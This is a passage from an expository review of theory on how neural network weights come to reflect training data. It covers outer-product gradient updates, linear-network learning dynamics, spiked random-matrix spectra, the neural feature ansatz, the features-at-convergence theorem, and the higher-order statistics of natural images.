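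None of these transformer experiments both keeps the covariances and aligns the layers, so they do not show whether the method of Guth and colleagues would work on transformers. Their theorems cover fully connected and convolutional networks, which do not multiply activations by one another as attention does.

### What each description keeps

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons shows how much each description leaves out.

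| Description | Numbers | What it keeps | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 2 | The overall size of the weights | How untrained networks typically behave, and the trained function in the lazy limit if one adds the architecture and the training data |
| Spectrum | 1,000 | How strongly the layer stretches its special directions | The greatest amplification the layer can produce, but not for which input |
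| Covariance | 500,500 | The spectrum and the input directions | Which inputs the layer amplifies, and much of the accuracy of some wide networks if one aligns the layers on data |
| Full matrix | 1,000,000 | Every weight | Every output exactly, if one has all the layers, but not which training examples led to it |

The covariance has about half as many numbers as the matrix, so it compresses the matrix much less than the spectrum does. Most of those numbers may be unnecessary. In a scattering network with three hidden layers and a width of 128, Guth and colleagues found that about 30 directions of the covariance accounted for the classification accuracy.

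They also found that much of this information was available without labels. In the network with seven hidden layers, they compared the main directions of a layer's weight covariance with those of its input activations. The activation directions captured the learned weights almost as well as the covariance directions did, especially in the earlier layers, while the labels mattered more in later layers.

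## How does training write the data into the weights?

Gradient descent encourages this match between weights and activations because it builds each update to a weight matrix from the activations that enter the layer.

### Updates as outer products

Suppose a layer receives the activations h and computes z = Wh. Its weights affect the loss ℓ on a training example only through z, so the chain rule gives

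∂ℓ/∂W = δhᵀ, where δ = ∂ℓ/∂z

The vector δ is the backward error signal. It lists how much the loss would rise if each neuron's weighted sum rose slightly, and the training program calculates it by working back from the output. The matrix δhᵀ is an outer product, whose entry in row j and column k is δⱼhₖ. If δ = (1, −2) and h = (3, 1), its rows are (3, 1) and (−6, −2). One step of gradient descent on a batch of B examples changes the weights by

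ΔW = −(η/B) Σᵢ δᵢhᵢᵀ

Each row of ΔW is a mixture of the batch's activations. For a new activation vector h′, the layer's output changes by

ΔW h′ = −(η/B) Σᵢ δᵢ(hᵢ · h′)

so a training example alters the response to a new input only if their activations overlap. In MNIST, for instance, some pixels near the edge are black in every training picture. If black is coded as 0, the weights from those pixels never receive a gradient, and they keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them.

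The neural tangent kernel has the same structure. A layer's contribution to Θ(x, x′) is (δ · δ′)(h · h′), where δ and δ′ are gradients of the output instead of the loss. Two inputs count as similar if they resemble each other both in what enters the layer and in how the output depends on what leaves it.

The outer-product form is exact for plain gradient descent, but language-model developers mostly use Adam and related optimizers, which rescale each weight's update separately. The rescaled update still depends on the activations but is no longer a mixture of them.

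One can also follow WᵀW, which determines the singular values and the input singular vectors. *The Reference Matters* (2026) derives its change to first order in the learning rate. If gᵢ = Wᵀδᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations hᵢ, then

Δ(WᵀW) ≈ −(η/B) Σᵢ (gᵢhᵢᵀ + hᵢgᵢᵀ)

These changes accumulate over training, so the difference between a network's WᵀW before and after fine-tuning reflects the activations and gradients computed during fine-tuning.

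### One linear layer

The simplest case to solve is a single linear layer trained with squared error. Liao and Couillet (2018), in *The Dynamics of Learning*, write out its whole training path. Along an eigenvector of the data covariance with eigenvalue λ, the weight at time t is

w(t) = e^(−λt) w(0) + (1 − e^(−λt)) w*

where w* is the least-squares solution and one unit of time is 1/η steps. In the two-pixel example, the weight for the direction in which both pixels brighten together (eigenvalue 1.9) covers half the distance to its final value in 0.36 time units, and the weight for the direction in which they differ (eigenvalue 0.1) takes 6.9. In a direction where the data do not vary at all, λ is zero and the random starting weight stays for ever. There are always such directions when a network has more inputs than training examples.

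Liao and Couillet apply the Marchenko–Pastur law to the covariance of noisy training data, not to the weights. For two classes of examples with opposite means, this lets them calculate the test error at every moment of training. They find that overfitting gets worse as the number of examples approaches the number of input features, and that stopping early protects against it. They also find that starting from random weights can lower the final accuracy.

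### Two linear layers

Adding a second linear layer changes the order in which the network learns, though it does not let the network compute anything new. Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved this case exactly in 2014, and Simon and colleagues treat their work as a model for the field. Suppose f(x) = W₂W₁x, the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and y is the list of target outputs. The average of yxᵀ over the data is the input–output correlation matrix. Each of its singular values s measures how strongly one pattern in the inputs correlates with one pattern in the outputs.

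If the starting weights are small and already point along these patterns, each pattern evolves independently of the others. Let a and b be its strengths in the first and second layers, so that its strength in the whole network is u = ab. The gradient for each layer is the remaining error times the strength in the other layer:

da/dt = (s − u)b and db/dt = (s − u)a

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and u obeys du/dt = 2u(s − u). The solution is an S-shaped curve:

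u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

The network's learned strength for a correlation of strength s starts at u₀ and reaches half its final size at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). With u₀ = 0.001, this takes about 1.33 time units for a correlation of strength 3 and about 3.45 for one of strength 1. The table compares the share of each correlation that the network has learned with the share learned by a single linear layer that starts from zero on the same data.

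| Time | Two layers, strength 3 | Two layers, strength 1 | One layer, either strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

With one layer, both correlations rise together. With two, each layer's learning speed is limited by the other, so a weak pattern stays near zero for a long time while a strong one grows quickly. Starting from 0.000001 instead of 0.001 moves the half-way points to 2.49 and 6.91, which more than doubles the gap between them. Simon and colleagues report that greater depth, weight decay and noisier batches also strengthen this preference for the strongest patterns. The preference may help generalisation, because accidental correlations in a training set tend to be weaker than real ones, and a network that stops training in time has not yet learned the accidental ones.

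When training ends, each layer scales the two input patterns by √3 and 1, so the weight spectrum directly reflects how strong the correlations in the data are.

Nonlinearity removes this separation. In a ReLU network, an example changes a neuron's incoming weights only if it activates the neuron, so each neuron learns from correlations over a different subset of the data, and the subsets shift as the weights change. In XOR, if the inputs are coded as −1 and 1, neither is correlated with the answer, so the theory predicts that a linear network learns nothing. A ReLU network can solve XOR because each neuron learns from only some of the four cases, and within those cases the inputs and the answer may be correlated.

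For real networks, the theory therefore predicts only qualitatively that they learn strong and simple structure first and the rest in stages. Simon and colleagues cite several experiments in which nonlinear networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones. Theorists have also solved some nonlinear models, mostly with artificial data, but each model captures only part of the behaviour, and no common framework covers them all.

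### Spikes added to a random matrix

Real networks do not start aligned with their task. The outer products that training adds also depend on the random starting matrix X, whereas the formula of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi requires them to be independent of it. The next layer's activations depend on Xv, and the backward signal passes through the same weights.

This dependence can change the spectrum. The 250 by 1,000 matrix X from the earlier examples sends an input direction v to an output of length about 0.5. Suppose that training reinforces this response by adding a pattern of strength 0.6 with the same output direction as Xv. The layer now stretches v by 1.1, compared with 0.78 for an independent pattern of the same strength. The reinforcing pattern also produces an outlier at about 1.57, while the independent one stays hidden in the bulk, because reinforcement lowers the strength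 needed for a visible outlier from 0.71 to about 0.37. Applying the formula for independent patterns to this outlier would give a strength of 0.98 instead of 0.6.

Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, extend the theory to such coupled spikes. They write the trained matrix as

W(T) = W(0) + (1/√N) Σₜ g(t)φ(t)ᵀ

where N is the number of inputs, φ(t) is a vector of activations and g(t) is a backward signal. For very wide networks, they calculate two kinds of average. The first is how similar the activations, or the backward signals, are at different moments of training. The second is how strongly each would respond to a small push at an earlier moment. From these averages they build a matrix A(z) with 4S rows, where S is the number of spikes. The bulk keeps its Marchenko–Pastur shape, and an outlier sits at each value of z for which the determinant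 of A(z) is zero. Before training there are no such values. The first one appears when the accumulated updates are strong enough to push a singular value out of the bulk.

In a tanh network with three hidden layers and ten inputs, the predicted path of the largest eigenvalue closely matched the measured one. For image classifiers, solving the equations takes too much computation, so Lauditi and colleagues checked only the theory's qualitative predictions. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a few singular values left a bulk that otherwise did not move, and the paths of these outliers were nearly the same at all widths from 256 to 2,048. This agreement depended on μP, a way of scaling the weights and learning rates with width that preserves feature learning. Under μP, a learning rate tuned on a small network often suits a larger one. According to the theory, this happens in linear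 networks because the outliers develop at about the same speed at every width under μP, which they do not under the scaling that leads to lazy training.

The division of the spectrum into a fixed bulk and a few outliers fails for larger tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the whole bulk shifted towards smaller values and grew a tail on the right. In GPT-style language models trained on 4 billion tokens, the spectra departed further, and no such division described them. Lauditi and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible outputs. With ten classes, the output error has ten components, which limits how many independent patterns each step can add in a linear network. A language model with a width of 768 that chooses among 50,000 tokens has no such limit. Their model of this case covers a single training step in a linear network, where it does produce a changed bulk.

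The number of outputs cannot be the only factor, because the fully connected networks that Nishikawa and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 also had only ten outputs but developed far more than a few outliers. The theory assumes that the width is much larger than the number of training steps times the batch size, which is far from true in ordinary training runs.

### Outliers without information about the target

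Even when training produces clear outliers, they may not record anything useful. In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) trained a two-layer network to imitate a function that depended on only one direction of its 1,000-dimensional input. They split the first-layer weights into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part cannot help, because the target does not depend on those directions of the input, which are pure noise.

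They showed that stochastic gradient descent nevertheless creates outliers there. Each training example adds the outer product of a signal v and the irrelevant part g of the input. The vector g is random and differs between examples, but the entry of v for neuron i is roughly the network's error times aᵢ, the weight that connects this neuron to the output. All neurons share the same error, and the aᵢ change slowly, so the updates have similar output directions and add up to a pattern that stands out from the bulk. The pattern's input direction is a weighted sum of the g vectors from past examples.

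With 1,000 neurons and 2,000 examples, the largest squared singular value of the irrelevant part averaged 63.3 over five runs, compared with a Marchenko–Pastur edge of 4 at the start. This outlier accounted for only 5.5% of the variance of the irrelevant weights, but that was equal to 40% of the variance of the useful part. Halving the size of the problem barely changed the share per neuron, so the outlier is not an accident of small networks.

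Demir and Doğan prove that, in an approximate version of the network, the outliers add a nonnegative term to the test error because they make the output vary with irrelevant inputs. When they froze the directions of the irrelevant weights, test error was lower than with ordinary training. Freezing also stopped those weights from growing, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the outliers. Their theorems exclude ReLU, which their main simulations use, and they know which inputs are irrelevant only because they designed the task. In real data, a direction that is useless for one task may matter for another. Still, a method that treats every outlier as learned structure would include these, which mostly reflect noise in the training set.

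### Noise from random batches

The choice of batches also affects the spectrum. Aarts and colleagues model the squared singular values xᵢ with the Dyson Brownian motion equation, which contains an average push Kᵢ, random noise and a repulsion between neighbouring values. Aarts (2025), in *Stochastic gradient descent and Random Matrix Theory*, explains how the equation depends on the learning rate η and the batch size B. The gradient on a batch equals the full gradient plus an error that shrinks as 1/√B, so one step moves the weights by an average amount proportional to η and a random amount proportional to η/√B. The repulsion comes from the squared noise, so it scales as η²/B.

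If training continues until the pushes balance, the squared singular values settle into the distribution

P(x₁, x₂, …) ∝ Πᵢ<ⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| × exp(−Σᵢ Vᵢ(xᵢ)/gᵢ²)

where Vᵢ is the potential whose downhill slope gives the push Kᵢ, and gᵢ is the noise strength. Physicists call this a Coulomb gas, because the first factor describes charges that repel one another. The exponent scales as B/η, so the typical spread of each value around its target grows as √(η/B). Quadrupling the batch size halves it.

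Aarts and colleagues tested this on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with a single weight matrix that learns to reproduce the statistics of its training data. Their data came from a simulated physical field with ten known target values, eight of which formed four identical pairs. Training without noise would give both members of a pair the same value, but the trained network never did. The gaps within all four pairs followed the Wigner surmise, and their average size depended on η/B as predicted. Training with a finite batch size and learning rate therefore cannot exactly reach even a target that the network could represent exactly.

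This account is quantitative when the target spectrum is known. For transformers, Aarts asks whether a final target spectrum exists, and the theory does not yet explain the power-law tail in their spectra.

### The neural feature ansatz

The theories so far describe how the weights move. The neural feature ansatz is a proposal about where they end up. (An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer.) Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that, for each layer of a trained network,

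WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ)∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

Here ∇f(hᵢ) is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's input on training example i. The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Its diagonal entries give the average squared sensitivity of the output to each input, and its leading eigenvectors are the input directions to which the output is most sensitive on average. The ansatz therefore relates the weights to the gradients of the learned function, averaged over the data. Apart from a constant factor, WᵀW is also the covariance that Guth and colleagues used to redraw their networks, so the ansatz offers an explanation of where that covariance comes from.

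Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on four tasks using photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie. For the first layer, the correlation between the two sides ranged from 0.970 to 0.998. Across 121 tasks using tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. In those experiments they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing, which removes most of the random part.

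The ansatz can also show what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, and the AGOP indicated that it relied mainly on the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test picture with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66%. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance.

The AGOP needs only a function and data, so one can use it without a neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues start with a kernel machine, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training example. They fit it, compute its AGOP, use the result to reweight the inputs, and repeat. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports that this procedure learns modular arithmetic with a delay like that of grokking. If grokking can happen without gradient descent on layers of weights, its cause is probably how the learner finds the relevant features.

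*Emergence in non-neural models* notes that for neural networks the match is usually close but imperfect, and varies with the initialization, architecture, data and training procedure. Simon and colleagues call the ansatz heuristic and inexact, though often strikingly accurate for the leading eigenvectors.

### When the ansatz holds

For linear networks, the ansatz can be proved with one correction. With two layers, the gradient of the output does not depend on the input, and the AGOP is W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. If the layers are balanced, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, the AGOP equals (W₁ᵀW₁)², so the correction is to take the square root of the AGOP, which gives W₁ᵀW₁. In Saxe's model, for example, a correlation of strength 3 gives an eigenvalue of 9 in the AGOP and 3 in W₁ᵀW₁.

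*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that for L balanced linear layers, W₁ᵀW₁ equals the average gradient outer product (AGOP) to the power 1/L. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ constant, so a balanced network, where this difference is zero, stays balanced, and an unbalanced one stays unbalanced. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the difference as e^(−2λt), so the ansatz eventually holds for ordinary random starts too. In the paper's experiments, the match took longer to develop in deeper networks.

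They also give a ReLU network for which no power works. It adds the positive parts of two inputs:

f(x) = max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0)

Two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) compute this exactly, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. If the inputs are spread evenly over the four combinations of signs, the AGOP has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, while those of the identity matrix are equal, so WᵀW is not proportional to any positive power of the AGOP. But if we add a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero, the function stays the same and WᵀW has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is proportional to the AGOP. The ansatz can therefore be true of one network and false of another that computes the same function. This makes it a claim about which weights training produces, and a proof would have to analyze the training process.

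The choice of optimiser may also matter. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) trained ReLU networks with polar updates, which make the singular values of each update equal. The directions on which the target depended held 83–90% of the AGOP's total but only 29–50% of the total squared weight. If the two were simply proportional, these shares would be equal. The paper did not test a square root or other power of the AGOP, which would spread its total more evenly and might close part of the gap.

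A network whose weights closely match its AGOP may still generalise poorly. Tansley and colleagues point out that adding a large constant to a perfect function makes every answer wrong but leaves its gradients, and so its AGOP, unchanged.

### The features-at-convergence theorem

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the guess with an equation that they can derive. Training with weight decay minimises the average loss plus (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. When it has converged, the gradient of this total is zero:

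λW + (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

Multiplying by Wᵀ on the left and writing gᵢ = Wᵀδᵢ, as before, gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ

A network that multiplies its input by a single weight w is trained on one example, with input and target both equal to 1. If the loss is half the squared error and the weight decay is λ = 0.1, training ends at w = 1/1.1, or about 0.909. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is then (w − 1)w, or about −0.083, and dividing it by −λ gives 0.83, which is w². Weight decay keeps the network from fitting the example perfectly, and the gradient from the small remaining error balances the decay, so the weight stops changing.

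Unlike the ansatz, this equation has no exponent to choose, and it determines both the size and the shape of WᵀW. In networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it generally matched the weights at the end of training better than the ansatz did. It also did better than a third proposal, the equivariant ansatz, which uses gradients of the loss instead of gradients of the output. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues used the new equation in the kernel procedure, average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets was 85.2%, against 85.1% with the AGOP and 83.7% without feature learning. They argue that the two matrices usually resemble each other because both add up the same products of training examples and differ only in how they weight them.

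The two can also disagree almost completely. Boix-Adsera and colleagues designed a target, 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and data in which nearly every input was (1, 1, 0, 0). On those inputs the output depends only on x₁ and x₂, so these dominate the AGOP. But the network must also fit the rare other inputs, and x₃x₄ has a much larger coefficient, so most of the weight goes to x₃ and x₄. After training, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068 for the AGOP and 0.994 for the new equation. Rare examples can therefore account for most of a layer's weights while contributing almost nothing to an average over the data.

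The theorem describes only the end of training. On CIFAR-10, its right-hand side correlated weakly with the weights for most of the run, and the correlation rose sharply only when the network had nearly fitted its data. The theorem also requires weight decay, which is common, and convergence, which large language models may never reach because developers stop training them when the budget runs out. Because the derivation uses only the fact that the gradient is zero, the equation also holds for a network that has memorised random labels. It relates the final weights to the training examples and the function, but the function that training reaches depends on the data.

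## How much of the explanation lies in the structure of the data?

Batterman and Woodward argue that the data are a crucial part of why networks generalise. Classical statistical learning theory bounds a network's error on new inputs using its training error, the number of training examples and its capacity, the range of functions it can fit. If a network can fit random labels, its capacity is so large that the bound is useless. The theory makes no assumptions about the data, so its bound has to hold for the worst possible dataset. Batterman and Woodward reply that photographs are far from the worst case.

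One argument is that natural images share unusual statistical regularities, and that training on them gives a network's weight matrices heavy-tailed spectra that mirror those regularities. On this account, the network then learns correlations among groups of three or more pixels to tell classes apart. Some steps in this argument have better support than others.

### Images that look alike at every scale

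In 1994 the physicists Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek analysed photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. They took the logarithm of each pixel's brightness and measured how much it varied at each spatial frequency k (the number of light–dark cycles per unit of visual angle). The result was a power law:

S(k) = A / k^(2−η), with η = 0.19

Doubling the frequency divides S by about 3.5 at any starting frequency, so no scale is special. Ruderman and Bialek also averaged the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32, which imitates zooming out. After they rescaled the block averages to equal variance, the distribution of contrast had the same shape at every block size. When Ruderman later converted all the pictures to pure black and white, η changed only from 0.19 to 0.20.

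Ruderman explained the scaling with a simple model in which cardboard shapes, each painted a single shade of grey, fall at random on the ground and later shapes partly cover earlier ones. Two pixels have the same shade if they lie on the same shape and unrelated shades otherwise. The correlation between them is therefore proportional to the chance that they lie on the same shape. That chance follows a power law if the apparent sizes of the shapes do. Batterman and Woodward conclude that images are smooth within objects and change abruptly at their edges, at every scale. They conjecture that gradient descent suits such images because it tends to find smooth functions.

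Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, found a similar regularity in the collections on which researchers train networks. They computed the covariance matrices of five image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and ranked the eigenvalues by size. Beyond roughly the ten largest, the eigenvalues followed

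λᵢ ∝ i^(−s)

where i is the rank and s lies between 1 and 1.5. For Fashion-MNIST s was about 1.25, so the data vary about 42% as much along the 200th direction as along the 100th. As Levi and Oz added noise to the pictures, s fell to 0, the value for independent pixels, which vary equally in every direction.

### What a power law in the covariance can show

The difference between these spectra and those of uncorrelated Gaussian data does not imply that classification needs statistics beyond means and covariances, although Batterman and Woodward take it as a sign that it does. A covariance matrix describes only pairs of pixels, and Gaussian data can have any covariance matrix. Levi and Oz reproduced the power law using Gaussian data with long-range correlations, which have no structure beyond pairs. The gaps between eigenvalues are even less informative, since they follow the Wigner surmise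 for real images, correlated Gaussian data and uncorrelated Gaussian data.

Levi and Oz acknowledge that their analysis ignores spatial information, so it does not cover the full statistics of the images. The abstract of the 2025 published version, *The Underlying Universal Statistical Structure of Natural Datasets*, again attributes the power law to correlations that Gaussian data can have.

The same problem affects the exponent η, which Batterman and Woodward also read as a sign of non-Gaussian structure. Gaussian noise with the same S(k) would look like blotchy clouds, with no trees or rocks. The distribution of contrast is better evidence, because it had fatter tails than a Gaussian at every block size.

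### Correlations among three or more pixels

If we code a white pixel as 1 and a black one as −1, the two-point correlation of pixels x₁ and x₂ is the average of x₁x₂ over many images (when white and black are equally common). The three-point correlation is the average of x₁x₂x₃, and so on up to N points.

Suppose images have three pixels, each 1 or −1. Images of class A show the patterns (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) equally often, and images of class B show the other four patterns equally often. In both classes, each pixel is 1 half the time and each pair of pixels matches half the time, so the means and two-point correlations are zero. The three-point correlation is 1 in class A and −1 in class B. A classifier that uses only means and covariances can do no better than guess, while one that multiplies the three pixels is always right.

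To look for such structure in real images, Batterman and Woodward worked with the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch on black-and-white MNIST digits. For each digit and each possible shift, they computed the probability that a pixel and its shifted neighbour are both white, averaged over all positions. They then added a third pixel at a fixed offset of 4 pixels in one direction and 8 in the other. The three-point plots of different digits, such as fours and sevens, look more distinct than the two-point plots. This is a comparison by eye, and they did not measure how well either kind of plot could classify a digit.

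MNIST is also a weak test of whether classification needs more than pairwise correlations between pixels. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) generated fake pictures that match the means and covariances of a class and are otherwise as random as possible. The fake MNIST digits are clearly recognisable, while the fake CIFAR-10 pictures look nothing like their classes. Batterman and Woodward's two-point plots separate digits poorly partly because they average over positions, which leaves about 1,500 distinct numbers per plot, whereas the full covariance matrix of a 784-pixel digit has about 308,000. The CIFAR-10 pictures therefore support Batterman and Woodward's claim about higher-order correlations better than their own experiment does.

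### Learning simple statistics first

Batterman and Woodward rely on *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) to show that networks use these correlations. Refinetti and colleagues conjecture that a network first classifies inputs by their means, then by their covariances, and later by higher-order statistics.

They worked this out for a single neuron with output σ(w · x). If we expand σ in powers of w · x, the gradient becomes a sum of terms that contain averages of (w · x)ᵏxᵢ. Such an average multiplies k + 1 inputs together, so it depends on correlations of up to k + 1 points. While w · x is small, the low powers dominate. The term with k = 0 moves the weights towards m, the difference between the two classes' means. The next term moves them towards

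w ∝ C⁻¹m

where C is the covariance within the classes. Statisticians call this Fisher's linear discriminant.

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels have variance 1 and correlation 0.9 within each class, and the first pixel is brighter by 1 on average in one class than in the other. The means alone give weights (1, 0), which classify about 69% of Gaussian examples correctly. Using the covariance as well changes the weights to (1, −0.9). Subtracting the second pixel removes most of the variation the pixels share, and accuracy rises to about 87%.

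In Refinetti and colleagues' artificial task, four-point correlations then turned the weights further towards the perfect solution. The neuron was using more of the data's statistics, but it was not computing a more complex kind of function, because its boundary between the classes stayed a straight line throughout.

Deep networks are too complicated for this calculation, so Refinetti and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 separately on CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of it, starting from the same weights each time. They tested every network on real CIFAR-10 images.

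| Training pictures | What they preserve | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples | The mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Samples from generative adversarial networks | Some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Samples from a diffusion model | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

A full run with the stated settings takes about 78,000 steps, so means and covariances account for the network's accuracy during less than 0.1% of training. The order was the same in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so it does not depend on random starting weights.

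Belrose and colleagues reversed the experiment by training on real pictures and testing on altered ones. They edited pictures of one class to have the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 steps, one convolutional network assigned over 40% of the edited pictures to the new class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. This share fell with further training, as the network came to rely on features that the editing had not changed.

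Belrose and colleagues prove that the frequencies of short token sequences play the same role in text as correlations between pixels do in images. They tested Pythia models on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or of neighbouring pairs. The models' loss on this text reached a low point between 64 and 256 training steps, rose until about 1,000 steps, and then fell again. They suggest that the later fall came from in-context learning, in which a model picks up the statistics of a text while processing it. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that image generators also learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones.

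The order in which networks learn patterns may come from the data. *Position* (2026), an essay that calls for more study of training, suggests that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first. They would then learn low-order statistics first only because these happen to describe the most frequent patterns in nature or in the datasets people collect. To tell whether frequency or simplicity determines the order, one would need data in which complex patterns are common and simple ones rare.

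Some theories succeed while treating images as Gaussian, which seems to contradict the claim that higher-order structure matters. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) predict how a kernel machine's test error falls as its training set grows, using only the covariance matrix of the inputs and a breakdown of the target function into polynomials. Their key approximation is provable for Gaussian data, and they find that real images are often "Gaussian enough" for it to work. They also find that fully connected networks that learn features acquire the polynomials in the predicted order.

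The three-pixel example shows why there need be no contradiction. If we pool the two classes, all eight patterns are equally common and the pixels are independent. All the three-point structure is in the relation between the pixels and the label, which Karkada and colleagues include in their description of the target function. A theory can therefore leave out higher-order correlations among the pixels and still account for those needed for classification.

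### Do weight spectra copy the data?

Batterman and Woodward use Martin and Mahoney's finding of heavy-tailed weight spectra to argue that the weights take on the statistics of the data. They write that the power laws for the data and the weights have matching exponents, but these exponents measure different things. Levi and Oz describe how the data's eigenvalues fall with rank, whereas Martin and Mahoney describe the density of the weights' eigenvalues. A rank exponent s corresponds to a density exponent of 1 + 1/s, so the image datasets have density exponents between about 1.7 and 2. Martin and Mahoney associate good training with density exponents from 2 to 6. The two ranges meet only at about 2, and most weight spectra have lighter tails than the data.

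The same data can also produce different weight spectra, as in Martin and Mahoney's experiment with batch size. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, using higher learning rates for smaller batches. The images were the same each time, so the difference must come from the training settings.

Weight spectra can also become heavy-tailed when the data have no heavy tails. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) uses artificial tasks with Gaussian inputs, in which the answer depends on only a few input directions. Depending on the training, the weight spectrum stayed unchanged, gained one outlier or became heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, the leading singular vectors lined up with those directions, and the network generalised best. A heavy tail can therefore result from learning the task, even without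 a power law in the inputs.

Random batches are not essential either. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) cites experiments in which large steps computed on the whole training set produced an outlier and then a heavy tail. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) shows that the optimisation itself can give individual weights heavy tails, but leaves a proof for spectra to future work.

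The comparisons of weights with activations by Guth and colleagues and by Staats and colleagues are better evidence that weights mirror data, because they match particular directions in the weights with particular directions in the data. A comparison of two power laws cannot do this.

### Data or the class of functions?

A referee objected to Batterman and Woodward that one can always restate a fact about the data as a limit on the network. If training tends to produce smooth functions and smooth functions suit images, one could say that the network effectively has a smaller class of functions, without mentioning the data.

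Batterman and Woodward accept that this is sometimes possible, but give examples that do not fit it well. One is the contrast between real and random labels, where the preference for smooth functions stays the same and only the data differ. Another is that most photographs show something that is clearly a cat or clearly a dog, so few examples lie near the boundary between the classes. This makes learning easier, and the number of examples near the boundary can vary while the class of functions stays the same. They also cite research in which networks did worse than methods based on decision trees on tables of data, which lack the smoothness and local correlations of images.

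These examples show that the class of functions is not enough. The random labels also count against part of Batterman and Woodward's own account. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the images, so the scaling law, the covariance spectrum and all the correlations among pixels in the dataset as a whole stay the same. Yet generalisation disappears, because shuffling removes the statistical differences between images with different labels. The structure of natural images may make the task learnable, but the explanation also needs the relation between images and labels.

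Simon and colleagues reach a similar position from the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no single learning strategy generalises on completely arbitrary data. Since similar networks succeed on images, sound and text, these kinds of data must have something in common. Simon and colleagues suggest power laws (such as Zipf's law for word frequencies), sparse patterns and hierarchical structure.

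### Training dynamics against data

A rival view credits training more than data. Its supporters point out that any two classes of images that differ at all differ in some correlation, so saying that a network uses "higher-order correlations" hardly narrows down what it has learned. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, which form about 4.8 billion triples, but there are only 50,000 training images. Something has to select the few combinations that matter, and on this view the architecture and the training process do so. Training might resemble natural selection, with groups of weights competing to reduce the loss and the data providing only the environment.

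The batch size experiments support this view for spectra. There is direct evidence that the data affect what a network can do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes artificial tasks in which transformers developed in-context learning only if the training data contained many rare classes and items appeared in bursts. It also describes three language models with 6.9 billion weights that Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained on differently filtered text. Filtering removed knowledge that served as a stand-in for dangerous biological expertise.

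Simon and colleagues also report that diffusion models with different architectures produce nearly identical images when they start from the same noise. They attribute this to inductive biases that the architectures share, but a supporter of the data-centred view could attribute it to the common training set.

### Are networks like gases?

The same disagreement appears in online discussions among AI researchers about whether anyone can understand a network with hundreds of billions of weights. Optimists compare the weights with the molecules of a gas. Nobody can follow every molecule in an engine, but engineers need only the simple laws that relate pressure, volume and temperature. Critics reply that a few weights can have a disproportionate effect on a network, whereas no single molecule matters to a gas.

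Many results about very wide networks hold for almost any training data. Under lazy training, for instance, the architecture and the variance of the starting weights determine the neural tangent kernel, whether the network trains on encyclopedia articles or on noise. If intelligent behaviour appears only after training on meaningful data, results that hold equally for meaningless data cannot explain it.

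Scaling laws describe how the test loss of large networks falls as a power law in the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. In 2022 Alexander Maloney and colleagues derived such laws from a model with random, untrained features and data whose covariance has a power-law spectrum. Such data need not contain anything a person would recognise as knowledge.

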